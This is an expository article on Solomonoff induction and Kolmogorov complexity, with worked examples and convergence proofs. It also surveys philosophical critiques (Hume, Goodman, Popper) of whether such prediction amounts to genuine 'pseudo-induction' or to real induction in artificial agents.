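# Pseudo-induction: Solomonoff's prior and Kolmogorov complexity as a substitute for inductive inference in artificial agents

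## Predicting by program length: the basic definitions

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical rule for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols already seen. Ray Solomonoff developed it in the early 1960s. The rule considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts by taking a weighted average of what the programs would print next. It is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the simplicity of data by the length of the shortest program that prints it. No computer can carry out the rule exactly, so an artificial agent that predicts in this style has to use a substitute. "Pseudo-induction" refers to the suspicion that the substitute, or perhaps the rule itself, only imitates inductive inference.

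Suppose the observations so far are ten zeros in a row. Most people would bet on an eleventh zero. A source that prints ten zeros and then ones would have produced the same record, and a fair coin produces it about once in a thousand tries. The reason for favouring an eleventh zero therefore has to come from outside the data.

### Hume's question and the Bayesian prior

Philosophers call a step from observed cases to unobserved ones, or to a general law, an inductive inference. Henderson uses the term this way in *The Problem of Induction*, a survey of the debate that David Hume began. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), Hume asked, "What is the foundation of all conclusions from experience?" Bread has nourished people in the past, and they expect the next loaf to do so too. Hume wanted to know what reasoning leads from that experience to the expectation.

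Hume found no argument that justifies inferring the future from the past. Logic alone cannot supply one, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction; we can coherently imagine something that falls like snow and tastes of salt. An argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past (Henderson calls this the Uniformity Principle), so using one to support that assumption is circular. Henderson stresses that Hume did not deny that people make such inferences; Hume attributed them to custom.

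Bayesian statistics starts from a list of hypotheses, each with a prior probability. It multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the data, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The results are the hypotheses' weights in the next prediction. This procedure does not solve the puzzle, because someone still has to choose the priors, and trying to be neutral does not determine them.

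The prediction after ten zeros depends on the prior. A prior spread evenly over all possible biases of a coin leads to Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after s zeros in n tosses, the next toss has a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of being zero. After ten zeros in ten tosses, that is 11/12, or about 0.92. A prior spread evenly over all sequences of eleven bits gives 1/2 instead, because exactly two of the 2,048 sequences begin with ten zeros, and one ends in 0 and the other in 1. With an even spread over sequences, no amount of data would ever change the prediction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) uses the same pair of priors, for balls drawn from an urn, to show how much two kinds of indifference can differ.

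Most Bayesians hold that a prior expresses inductive assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others, and that these assumptions have no absolute justification (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*). Solomonoff instead proposed a single prior for every prediction problem, provided that a computer could produce the pattern in the data.

### Where the theory came from

Solomonoff had attended the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's courses at the University of Chicago, and in 1956 he was one of about ten participants in the Dartmouth summer meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he set out the basic ideas in a technical report of November 1960. He developed them in a two-part journal paper in 1964. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) offered four models of induction,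 one of which drew its priors from the lengths of inputs to a universal computer. He acknowledged in the abstract, "Few rigorous results are presented." The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov independently arrived at the same measure of complexity while studying information and randomness, and published it in 1965. Gregory Chaitin, who was interested in randomness, was the third inventor; Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, dates his contribution to 1966. The measure is named after Kolmogorov, although Solomonoff had it earlier, as what Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, calls a side product of his approach to induction. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin supplied the rigorous framework around 1970, and the definitions below follow his version.

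### Strings, machines and programs

The theory treats all data as bit strings, which are finite sequences of 0s and 1s. The length of a string x is written |x|, the empty string is ε, and xa is x with the symbol a added at the end. If y begins with x, then x is a prefix of y. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that working only with sequences is not very limiting, because classification, regression and other learning tasks can all be framed as predicting how a sequence continues.

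A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines each move. Alan Turing described it in 1936 and argued that such a machine can compute whatever a person can work out by a fixed procedure. A machine halts with an answer on some inputs and runs forever on others, which causes much of the difficulty of the subject.

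A universal Turing machine reads a coded description of any other machine and behaves as that machine would. It amounts to a programming language, with the coded descriptions as programs. Program length is defined relative to one chosen universal machine, the reference machine U. Switching to another universal machine changes the length of the shortest program for any string by at most a constant, though the constant can be large.

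A program of n bits will get the weight 2^-n. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so if every string counted as a separate program, the programs of each length would together weigh 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. In his 1960 report, Solomonoff avoided this with an extra factor, (1 − ε)^k for strings of length k, where ε is a small number. Gács and Vitányi describe this factor as ad hoc. The later solution is to use a prefix-free set of programs, in which no program is a prefix of another. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the weights add up to at most 1.

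Bédard gives a geometric proof, treating each string as the first binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. A string of n bits covers an interval of length 2^-n. For example, 10 covers the interval from 1/2 up to 3/4. Two intervals overlap only when one string is a prefix of the other, so the intervals of a prefix-free set do not overlap, and their total length is at most 1. The set 0, 10, 110, 111 reaches this limit, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

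For sequences that may be infinite, the theory uses a monotone machine. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) defines this as a machine that reads its input from a one-way tape, writes its output to another one-way tape, and does its scratch work on a third tape. More input can lengthen the output but cannot change what the machine has already printed. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adopts this definition unchanged.

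### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x and then halt:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter compare one thousand 9s in a row with a thousand digits chosen at random. A short loop can print the 9s, but for a typical random number, no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole number. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" does not count as a description here because it does not specify which number. The definition extends from strings to functions, so the complexity K(μ) of a probability distribution μ is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

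Prediction requires a slightly different quantity, the monotone complexity Km(x), which is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. The program may print anything after x, because a forecaster who has seen x does not know whether the sequence is over.

### The Solomonoff prior

The Solomonoff prior M(x) adds up the weights of all the programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^-|p|, over all minimal programs p for which U(p) begins with x

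"Minimal" means that no shorter prefix of p makes the machine print x. Without this condition, the sum would count each program again for every string of unneeded bits added to its end.

To read the formula more concretely, suppose the input tape of U carries the results of fair coin tosses. The chance that the first |p| tosses spell out the program p is 2^-|p|. Summing these chances, as the formula does, gives the probability that U prints a sequence starting with x when its input is random. M(x) is therefore high for strings with short programs, because coin tosses are more likely to spell out a short program than a long one.

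To predict, one divides. After the string x, the Solomonoff predictor gives the next symbol a the probability

M(xa) / M(x)

which is the ordinary formula for a conditional probability.

K(x) depends only on the shortest program, while M(x) counts them all. Rathmanner and Hutter trace this practice of counting every program to a principle they find in Epicurus, that one should keep every theory consistent with the observations. They also show that a preference for short programs follows from equal treatment. Suppose that some program of at most L bits governs the world, and that all 2^L strings of L bits are equally likely. A program p shorter than L then begins 2^(L−|p|) of these strings, because the remaining L − |p| bits can be anything without affecting the output. Each string has probability 2^-L, so the total for p is 2^-|p|. Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation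 that fits, therefore seems to follow from this calculation, but the preference still depends on U, because the choice of machine determines which programs are short.

There is also a technical reason to count every program. Gács and Vitányi point out that weights based only on the shortest description are always powers of two, and so are their ratios. A rule built on these weights could never give the next bit a probability of 2/3. It can also break the laws of probability, as a small example shows.

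### A worked example with three programs

In this example, only three programs could have produced the ten zeros. Program A is 5 bits long and prints zeros forever. Program B is 9 bits long and prints ten zeros, then only ones. Program C is 3 bits long and copies the random bits that follow it on the input tape, so its output is like a series of fair coin flips. The lengths are invented, but the arithmetic is what the theory uses.

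| Program | Length | Weight before the data | Probability it gives to ten zeros | Weight after the data | Share of the total | Probability that it prints 0 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all zeros | 5 bits | 2^-5 | 1 | 2^-5 | 0.938 | 1 |
| B: ten zeros, then ones | 9 bits | 2^-9 | 1 | 2^-9 | 0.059 | 0 |
| C: fair coin | 3 bits | 2^-3 | 2^-10 | 2^-13 | 0.004 | 1/2 |

In units of 2^-13, the weights after the data are 256, 16 and 1, which sum to 273. All of A's weight and half of C's go to the next bit being 0, so the probability of a 0 is 256.5/273, or about 0.94.

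The fair coin begins with the largest weight of the three because it is the shortest program, but each zero halves its weight, and it ends with the smallest. B matches the data as well as A does, and its weight is 16 times smaller only because it is 4 bits longer. If the eleventh bit is a zero, B is ruled out and the probability of a twelfth zero rises to 0.999. If the eleventh bit is a one, A is ruled out, B holds nearly all the remaining weight, and the probability that the next bit is also a one is about 0.98.

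We can also make the same prediction using only the shortest program for each string. The shortest program for ten zeros is A, with 5 bits, and it is also the shortest for eleven zeros, so the value for another zero is 2^-5 / 2^-5 = 1. The shortest program for ten zeros and a one is B, with 9 bits, so the value for a one is 2^-9 / 2^-5 = 1/16. These values add up to more than 1, so they are not probabilities. The full sum avoids this because every program that contributes to M(x0) or M(x1) also contributes to M(x).

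The two quantities are still close. For the ten zeros, −log2 M(x) is 4.91, and the shortest program is 5 bits long. Gács and Vitányi state that, in general, −log2 M(x) never exceeds Km(x) and is at most 2 log2 Km(x) below it. Many authors therefore treat M(x) as roughly 2 to the power of minus the complexity. Sterkenburg warns that the match is not exact, even up to a constant.

The real sum has infinitely many terms. For the ten zeros alone, it includes every program whose output begins with ten zeros, however long the program is. One prints the zeros and then the digits of π, and another prints them and then an encoded Bible. All but a few of these programs have tiny weights, but nobody can list them all.

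### Why the probabilities fall short of one

An ordinary probability measure over sequences satisfies two equations. The empty string has probability 1, since every sequence begins with it, and the probability of x equals the probability of x0 plus that of x1. M does not satisfy the second equation, because some programs print x and then either halt or run forever without printing anything more. These programs count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1).

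Adding a fourth program, D, to the example shows the effect. D is 7 bits long, prints ten zeros and then loops forever without printing anything more. It adds 64 units to M(x), raising it from 273 to 337, and nothing to M(x0) or M(x1). The predictor now gives 0 a probability of 0.76 and 1 a probability of 0.05. The remaining 0.19 is the probability that there is no next bit.

A function with this kind of leak is a semimeasure. It satisfies only the inequalities

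ν(ε) ≤ 1 and ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1)

M has this leak at every string. Wood and colleagues prove that the missing share of M(x) is at least c · 2^-K(n), where n is the length of x and c is a fixed positive constant. The proof constructs programs that cause the leak by adding an instruction to the front of any program whose output begins with x. The instruction is to run that program until it has output n bits and then stop, so the new program prints x and nothing more. The new program is longer only by the instruction and the K(n) bits that specify n, so its weight is smaller by a factor that depends only on n.

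Solomonoff disliked the leak. According to Gács and Vitányi he welcomed Levin's framework with this one exception, and he kept up a long technical argument with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay in favour of repairing M by normalisation. His repair, in the notation of *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), starts from M_norm(ε) = 1 and shares out the probability of each string among its continuations in proportion to M:

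M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

With program D in the example, this restores the 0.94. A different remedy, which the same paper calls the measure mixture, discards every program that does not print forever. The remaining programs give a proper measure, up to a constant factor. Most of the literature keeps the leaky M because of what a computer can approximate.

### Three degrees of computability

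A quantity is computable if some program calculates it to any requested accuracy and always finishes. The three-program version of the prior is computable, and so are the probabilities of a coin with a bias of 1/3.

M(x) has a weaker property than computability. It is lower semicomputable (many papers say "enumerable"), which means that a program can approach it from below. One can do this by running all programs in rotation, first a few steps of the first program, then a few more steps of the first and some of the second, and so on, so that every program eventually gets as much time as it needs. Whenever a new minimal program prints x, one adds its weight to a running total. The total never falls and never exceeds M(x), but no one can tell at any stage how far below M(x) it still is, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print x at the next. *On the Computability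 of AIXI* describes M as a lower semicomputable semimeasure that is neither computable nor a measure.

The prediction is harder to approximate than M. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that sequence prediction requires the ratio of two values of M, and while the numerator and denominator are both still rising, their ratio can move either way. Suppose the search in the example finds the programs in the order C, A, B. With only the coin on the list, the estimate for the next zero is 0.5. It rises to 0.998 when A is found and drops to 0.94 with B. With finitely many programs, it settles there. With infinitely many, the estimates still converge, but they may rise and fall any number of times along the way, and an observer can never be sure that the last swing is over. A quantity that can be approximated in this way is called limit-computable. Sterkenburg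 gives a short proof that the Solomonoff predictor is limit-computable and nothing stronger.

### The prior as a weighted mixture

The table for the three programs can be read in two ways. In the first, A, B and C are hypotheses with prior weights of 2^-5, 2^-9 and 2^-3, and each assigns probabilities to sequences. In the second, every program has a fixed output, and C stands for a family of programs, each consisting of the three bits of C followed by the particular bits to copy. Exactly one member of this family is minimal for ten zeros. It is C followed by ten zeros, which is 13 bits long and so has the weight shown in the table, 2^-13.

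The same regrouping works for the full prior. Every program for U consists of a code I(i), which names the i-th monotone machine, followed by an input for that machine. Collecting the terms of the sum machine by machine gives

M(x) = Σ w_i · ν_i(x), with w_i = 2^-|I(i)|

Here ν_i(x) is the probability that the i-th machine, given coin tosses as input, prints a sequence that begins with x. The codes are prefix-free, so by Kraft's inequality the weights sum to at most 1. Apart from a technicality about the empty string, the functions ν_i are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures, so M is a Bayesian mixture over all of them. Levin showed that the prior from random programs and the mixture agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues later proved that the two definitions yield exactly the same class of functions. Each Solomonoff prior is such a mixture, and each such mixture with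 lower semicomputable weights is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine.

A theory that explains everything by programs still has room for chance, because a mixture of enough deterministic programs reproduces any random source that a computer can simulate. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of two doors, with a cat behind one and a dog behind the other. Each possible arrangement is fully determinate, but a person who assigns 60 per cent probability to one of them has a probabilistic forecast.

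Most of the theory's theorems rest on dominance, the property that M(x) ≥ w_i · ν_i(x) for every string x and every member ν_i of the mixture. It follows from the mixture form by dropping every term of the sum but one. M therefore gives each string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any one member gives it. In the example, M gives the ten zeros at least an eighth of the probability that the fair coin gives them. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* sets the fraction for a member ρ at 2^-K(ρ), so simple hypotheses have the strongest guarantee, and the bounds on the predictor's errors start from this guarantee. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) derives dominance directly from the coin-toss reading. The coin tosses produce an input beginning with a given string v with probability 2^-|v|, so M(x) is at least 2^-|v| times the probability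 that U prints x after reading v. Taking v to be the code of a machine gives the inequality for that machine.

But dominance is not enough to define M. Wood and colleagues take a dominant semimeasure, give each value of the first bit probability 1/2 so that no probability leaks there, and halve the probability of every longer string. The result is still dominant, with smaller fractions, but it cannot be a Solomonoff prior, because every Solomonoff prior leaks probability at the first bit.

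In 1964 Solomonoff described a simpler mixture, built only from the computable probability measures. That mixture is not itself computable, so it falls outside the class it mixes. A computer can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, because it can list all monotone machines, and their mixture M is also a lower semicomputable semimeasure. According to Sterkenburg, the reason for the whole construction is that Levin's enlarged class contains a universal element of its own. However, the predictor obtained by dividing one value of M by another is not even lower semicomputable.

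## What the word "pseudo-induction" is used to say

"Pseudo-induction" is not a standard term in the literature on Solomonoff's theory or on machine learning, and it has no agreed definition. The critics whose complaints come closest to the idea use other words. Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, distinguish "Baconian induction", which reasons from particular cases to universal laws, from "statistical induction", which estimates frequencies from samples, and argue that only the second exists. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, uses the term "machine induction". The philosopher Reza Negarestani, in an essay for the journal Glass Bead, objects to "purely inductive" models of intelligence because they rely too much on induction, not because they only appear to use it.

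Advocates speak of "universal induction". Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, credit Solomonoff with a "perfect" theory of induction (the quotation marks are theirs). People usually call the programs they can actually run "approximations", as in the title of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025). Sterkenburg quotes Solomonoff calling his own theory a kind of "gold standard" for induction systems.

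An approximation in this sense usually caps quantities that the ideal leaves unlimited, above all the number of computation steps. Raising the cap without limit would recover the ideal. Sterkenburg objects that any computable prediction method would then count as an approximation, because one can design a universal machine and choose a cap so that the capped search reaches only that method. Even a rule that predicts 1/2 whatever the data would qualify as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor.

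Some authors see no need for a qualifier such as "pseudo." *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) treats a large language model as a vast collection of probabilistic laws, each linking a stretch of text to its continuation. These laws are inferred from examples during training, and the paper concludes that the model's predictions are inductive inferences too.

If "pseudo-induction" is to mean anything definite, it has to be a computation that yields predictions as induction would but lacks whatever makes induction genuine. Critics disagree about what is missing, and their complaints amount to four separate charges:

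- The program that runs lacks the guarantee of reliability that recommended the ideal.
- The predictions depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language.
- The agent only calculates the consequences of a fixed prior, so whoever chose the prior took the inductive step.
- No procedure of this kind is induction, because knowledge grows in another way.

If an engineer had a machine with unlimited time and could compute M exactly, the complaint about the lost guarantee would no longer apply, because the machine would be running the ideal. The complaint about language would remain, because every reference machine has its own exact M. The other two complaints would also remain, because they concern the kind of procedure the machine carries out, which unlimited computing power would not change.

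### The lost guarantee

The main argument for Solomonoff's predictor is its universal reliability, meaning that on data from any computable source, its probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1. A predictor built from a short list of programs lacks this guarantee. If the three-program predictor of the earlier example receives the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the second symbol eliminates everything except the fair coin. From then on, the predictor gives each symbol a probability of 1/2, however long the alternation lasts. The full prior includes short programs that alternate, and they soon outweigh the coin.

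Adding an alternating program to the list would fix this case. But Sterkenburg holds that no computable approximation, however large, can be universally reliable, and that universal reliability was the ideal's only distinctive merit.

The statistician Olle Häggström made a related complaint in his 2013 blog post *Artificial intelligence and Solomonoff induction*, after reading Rathmanner and Hutter's treatise. He had trouble understanding how a procedure could be both optimal and impossible to carry out. He pointed out that asking an infallible oracle is just as impossible and arguably even more optimal. He suggested "upper bound on performance" as a better description and asked how close a real system could come to the bound. Hutter replied that he would be interested to hear of anything better that withstood comparable scrutiny.

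A theorem can settle the general form of this charge by constructing, for any computable predictor, a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. It would not show whether such sequences occur in practice. The forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether an AI that approximated the ideal would do as well as any other agent we might build. To answer that, someone has to build such approximations and compare their predictions with those of rival methods.

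### The arbitrary language

A different reference machine might swap the lengths of two programs in the example, the one for all zeros and the one for ten zeros followed by ones. With the same data and the same rule, the probability of another zero after ten zeros would then drop from 0.94 to 0.06.

Philosophers knew a version of this difficulty before they applied it to Solomonoff, and Negarestani retells it from Nelson Goodman. Call an emerald "grue" if someone observes it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every green emerald found so far is also grue, so the same evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which disagree about emeralds first observed after 2050. Goodman answered the seemingly natural objection that "green" is the simpler word by pointing out that a speaker brought up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before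 the date, green after) would need a date to define "green". The program that prints ten zeros and then ones has the same form as "grue", and it can be long or short depending on the reference machine.

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that a reference machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on some machine that everyone has agreed on. Häggström considers this circular, because that machine has to be chosen too.

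Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers the complaints about language and computability together. Advocates answer the first by pointing out that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate, and the second by pointing out that the priors have computable approximations. As Sterkenburg summarises the dilemma, advocates cannot give both answers at once. Two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions, even when the data come from a computable source. An agent's designer who replaces the ideal prior with a computable approximation may therefore lose the answer to the complaint about language.

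The charge would hold if two equally respectable languages gave clearly different predictions from as much data as an agent really has, and nobody had an independent reason to prefer one of them. Researchers can use proofs to bound the disagreement and determine whether it fades, and they can measure its size for a particular pair of languages and a realistic amount of data. But no theorem or measurement will show that one language deserves to be the standard, so the two sides can only argue about that.

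### The fixed prior

Choosing the reference machine fixes the value of M(xa)/M(x) for every possible x before the first observation arrives. The 0.94 in the example follows arithmetically from three program lengths. An agent that observes ten zeros and outputs 0.94 has used the observations to select one of these fixed values. On this view, whoever set the program lengths made the inference from past to future.

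Vitányi and Li attribute to Hume the argument that "true induction" is impossible because we can reach conclusions only by using known data and methods. On this argument, the only possible form of induction is deduction. The phrase "true induction" is the closest the literature on Solomonoff's theory comes to contrasting true induction with a false kind, but Vitányi and Li go on to present the theory as a success.

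Negarestani states the complaint as a logical argument. Carnap wrote c(h, e) = r for the statement that evidence e supports hypothesis h to degree r. If logic alone can prove such a statement, adding it to a report about the past gives no information about the future. Solomonoff's probabilities are provable in this way, because they are mathematical facts once the reference machine is fixed.

Karl Popper accepted that machines could perform a limited sort of induction, and described one in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, in a passage that Vaden Masrani quotes in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*. Steel and brass balls of various colours come out of a pipe, one every second, according to laws set by the machine's builder. For example, out of every hundred steel balls, 10 might be blue, 20 green, 30 red and 40 yellow. The machine has a magnetic needle to tell the metals apart, a colour detector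 and some counters. The builder has adjusted it to the kind of law that holds in its small world, but not to the actual laws, which it then discovers. Popper commented that the machine succeeds because "we have constructed our 'world'" to suit its rule, and that nobody can find out by induction whether conditions suit the rule. Masrani says the same of machine learning, where people choose the datasets so that induction will work on them.

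Nielson and Elton use swans as an example. In sixteenth-century Europe, even a seemingly valid random sample of swans would have contained only white ones, because the black ones lived in Australia. The sampler needed a theory that location mattered, which the sample could not supply. They argue that a Bayesian prior likewise has to draw on existing knowledge, and that people arrive at good priors by trial and error.

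Solomonoff's prior requires far weaker assumptions than Popper's builder made, but it still requires that a computable process generates the data. Sterkenburg, citing the philosopher Colin Howson, counts this as an inductive assumption. Negarestani considers the argument for preferring short programs circular. Advocates justify the preference by the predictor's reliability, but the proof of reliability assumes a computable source, and he argues that the preference amounts only to that assumption.

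The charge of pseudo-induction depends on two premises, that nothing in the procedure gives a reason for its own prior and that genuine induction requires such a reason. Most Bayesians do not expect an absolute justification for a prior, so they can accept the whole description without treating it as a criticism. Because both sides accept the same mathematics, the dispute is hard to settle by calculation. Experiments can usefully show which prior a trained network behaves as if it had, but whether working out the consequences of a prior counts as induction is a matter for argument.

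### A rival account of how knowledge grows

Popper also denied that people learn by induction at all. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he followed the usual definition of an inductive inference as one that goes from singular statements, such as reports of observations, to universal ones, such as theories. He held that scientists do not make such inferences, but guess at a solution to a problem and then try to refute the guess. Forrester (2020), in *Li and Vitanyi’s bad scholarship*, uses this view against two of the main advocates of Solomonoff's theory. He quotes Popper's statement that "we never draw inductive inferences" and instead discover regularities by trial and error.

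Whether Solomonoff's predictor performs induction depends on the definition. It easily meets Henderson's broad definition. It also meets that of Thornton (2011), who in *Is there any Need to Mention Induction?* defines induction as the process of predicting unseen data from seen data. The case is less clear under Popper's definition, because the predictor outputs a probability for the next symbol, which contains no universal statement.

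The same calculation also allows more than one description. In the example, the share of the weight on "all zeros" rises from 0.20 before the data to 0.94 after ten zeros. An inductivist will call this growing support for a general law, while a follower of Popper can call the three programs conjectures and point out that a single 1 in the data would eliminate "all zeros" for good. Buchholz and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* that falsification is central to the methodology of machine learning, although people commonly think of the algorithms as inferring general rules from past observations. Experiments on a predictor's output cannot distinguish between two descriptions that fit the same numbers.

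Habaraduwa objects that machine induction produces the wrong sort of thing, a fitted equation rather than an explanation. In 1801 the astronomer Joseph Piazzi made 22 observations of the asteroid Ceres before losing it in the sun's glare. Carl Friedrich Gauss fitted an equation with six parameters to them and predicted where Ceres would be. The equation took its form from Kepler's laws of planetary motion. In Habaraduwa's view, those laws were explanatory, but the fitted equation explained nothing. If knowledge consists of explanations, more accurate forecasts will not answer this objection.

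One version of the charge does seem testable. Nielson and Elton take from Donald T. Campbell the claim that all knowledge comes from variation and selection, which means producing candidate solutions and keeping the better ones. They find this pattern in the training of neural networks, where an inner loop adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors and an outer loop tries different settings for the training itself. A learning algorithm that used neither variation nor selection would count against Campbell. They offer as examples the naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies probabilities using a fixed formula, and the "normal equations", which solve a linear regression in one calculation. They conclude that Campbell may have been wrong to think knowledge has only one source.

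Masrani doubts this is a real test. The naive Bayes classifier goes through the possible classes, scores each and keeps the best, so it also fits the description of variation and selection. He thinks the description is broad enough to cover any algorithm. Nielson replied that he had treated the apparent clash between Popper and machine learning as a purely linguistic problem, and that his real interest was whether Campbell's claim held. Elton agreed with the criticisms and added that the paper was not meant to deny that inductive methods exist.

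## Proofs of what the ideal predictor achieves

The proofs about Solomonoff's predictor start from dominance. For a computable source μ and any string x, it takes the form

M(x) ≥ 2^-K(μ) · μ(x)

up to a constant factor that depends on the reference machine but not on x. The fraction 2^-K(μ) may be tiny, but it does not shrink as the data grow.

### A ceiling on the total log loss

If a predictor gave probability p to the symbol that then occurred, its log loss is −log2 p bits. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a probability of 0.94 costs 0.09. Losses add up from one prediction to the next while probabilities multiply, so the total loss on x is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to x as a whole. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality gives

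−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 μ(x) + K(μ)

The term −log2 μ(x) is the total loss of a forecaster who knows the source. The Solomonoff predictor therefore loses at most about K(μ) bits more than this forecaster, however long x is. If K(μ) is 100 and x has a million symbols, the average excess is at most about 0.0001 bits per symbol.

In the three-program example, the 5-bit program A predicts an all-zero sequence with certainty and has zero loss, so the mixture's total loss on that sequence is at most 5 bits. The actual losses are as follows.

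| Prediction | Probability given to 0 | Loss (bits) | Total so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.605 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2nd | 0.673 | 0.57 | 1.30 |
| 5th | 0.905 | 0.14 | 2.09 |
| 10th | 0.996 | 0.005 | 2.25 |
| 11th | 0.940 | 0.09 | 2.34 |
| 12th | 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.34 |

The total levels off at 2.34 bits. It stays well below the 5-bit ceiling because the weights of the three programs add up to only 0.158, and the predictor divides by that sum. In the full prior, rival programs take up much of the remaining weight, so the total can come closer to the ceiling.

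The same bound limits the number of wrong guesses by a forecaster that always guesses the more probable symbol. When it guesses wrong, the true symbol had probability at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to the total log loss. If a program generates the sequence deterministically, the forecaster can therefore make only about K(μ) wrong guesses. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) points out that one cannot expect better for binary sequences, since each symbol reveals at most one bit about the source.

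### The convergence theorem of 1978

When the source is random, even a forecaster who knows it will lose bets. The predictor's aim is then to match the source's probabilities, and Solomonoff proved in 1978 that it does. Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, state the theorem in terms of the error S_n. This is the squared difference between the probabilities that M and μ give to a 0 after n symbols, averaged over the strings of that length in proportion to their probability under μ. The theorem is

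S_0 + S_1 + S_2 + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

again up to a constant. (Other papers have K(μ) · ln 2 on the right, because they add the squared errors for both symbols.) For a source with K(μ) = 100 bits, the lifetime total is at most about 34.7. A predictor whose probabilities were off by 0.1 at every step would use this up in about 3,470 steps, so the errors have to become smaller or rarer.

The proof measures the distance between μ and M by their relative entropy, the average of ln(μ(x)/M(x)) over strings x of length n drawn from μ. By dominance, μ(x)/M(x) never exceeds 2^K(μ), so the relative entropy is at most K(μ) · ln 2 for every n. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* then shows line by line how to split the relative entropy into one term per predicted symbol. Both μ(x) and M(x) are products of next-symbol probabilities, and the logarithm of a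 product is a sum, so the relative entropy of whole strings equals the expected sum of the relative entropies of the single predictions.

A standard inequality, named after Mark Pinsker, links each term of the sum to the squared error. If the true probability of a 0 is p and the forecast is q, then

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≥ 2(p − q)²

For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the left side is 0.0204 and the right side is 0.02. Summing over all steps shows that twice the total squared error is at most K(μ) · ln 2, and halving both sides gives the theorem. The inequality still holds despite the leak in M, because taking probability away from the other symbol only increases the left side.

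An infinite sum of non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms tend to zero. *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* uses this to conclude that M's predictions converge to those of μ with probability 1. Convergence still fails on some sequences, which together have probability zero. Chernov and colleagues note that M's predictions can keep oscillating around the true values even on some sequences that count as random for μ by the strictest standard definition.

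Li and Vitányi also write that the expected error at the nth prediction falls faster than 1/n, which does not follow. If the error were 1/√n whenever n is a power of two and zero otherwise, the total would be only about 3.4, yet the error at n = 1,024 would be 1/32, far above 1/1,024. It does follow that such exceptions become rarer as n grows.

M's predictions about the whole future also converge. Rathmanner and Hutter apply this to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If a computable process samples the objects and never produces a non-black raven, the probability M gives to never seeing one tends to 1. Laplace's rule lacks this property. After ten zeros, it gives a further thousand zeros a probability of only 11/1,011, about 0.01, and this probability falls towards zero as the predicted run gets longer. The three-program mixture gives zeros forever a probability of 0.94, which is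 program A's share of the weight.

### From probabilities to decisions

Some wrong predictions cost more than others. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a patient who has cancer with a probability of 10 per cent. Missing a cancer costs 1, and treating a healthy patient costs 0.01. Treating then has an expected cost of 0.009 and not treating one of 0.1, so a doctor should treat although cancer is unlikely. For any such scale of costs between 0 and 1, they compare someone who decides by M with someone who decides by the true μ:

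(√Loss_M − √Loss_μ)² ≤ 2 · K(μ) · ln 2

With K(μ) = 100, the right side is about 139. If the informed decision-maker loses nothing, the user of M loses at most 139. If the informed one loses 10,000, the user of M can lose up to about 12,500, and for a loss of a million the limit is about 1,024,000. The excess grows but becomes a smaller fraction of the total. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives a similar bound for error counts, with an excess of the order of the square root of the number of errors the informed predictor makes.

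### What the weights contribute

In these proofs, the weight of μ affects only the size of the bound. Any other positive weight w would also give convergence, with −log2 w in place of K(μ). Sterkenburg therefore attributes the predictor's reliability to dominance and doubts that Occam's razor helps explain it. Rathmanner and Hutter answer that any other reasonable prior gives bounds that are about the same or weaker. Convergence does not require a preference for short programs, but no other computable way of assigning weights can improve the bound by more than a constant number of bits.

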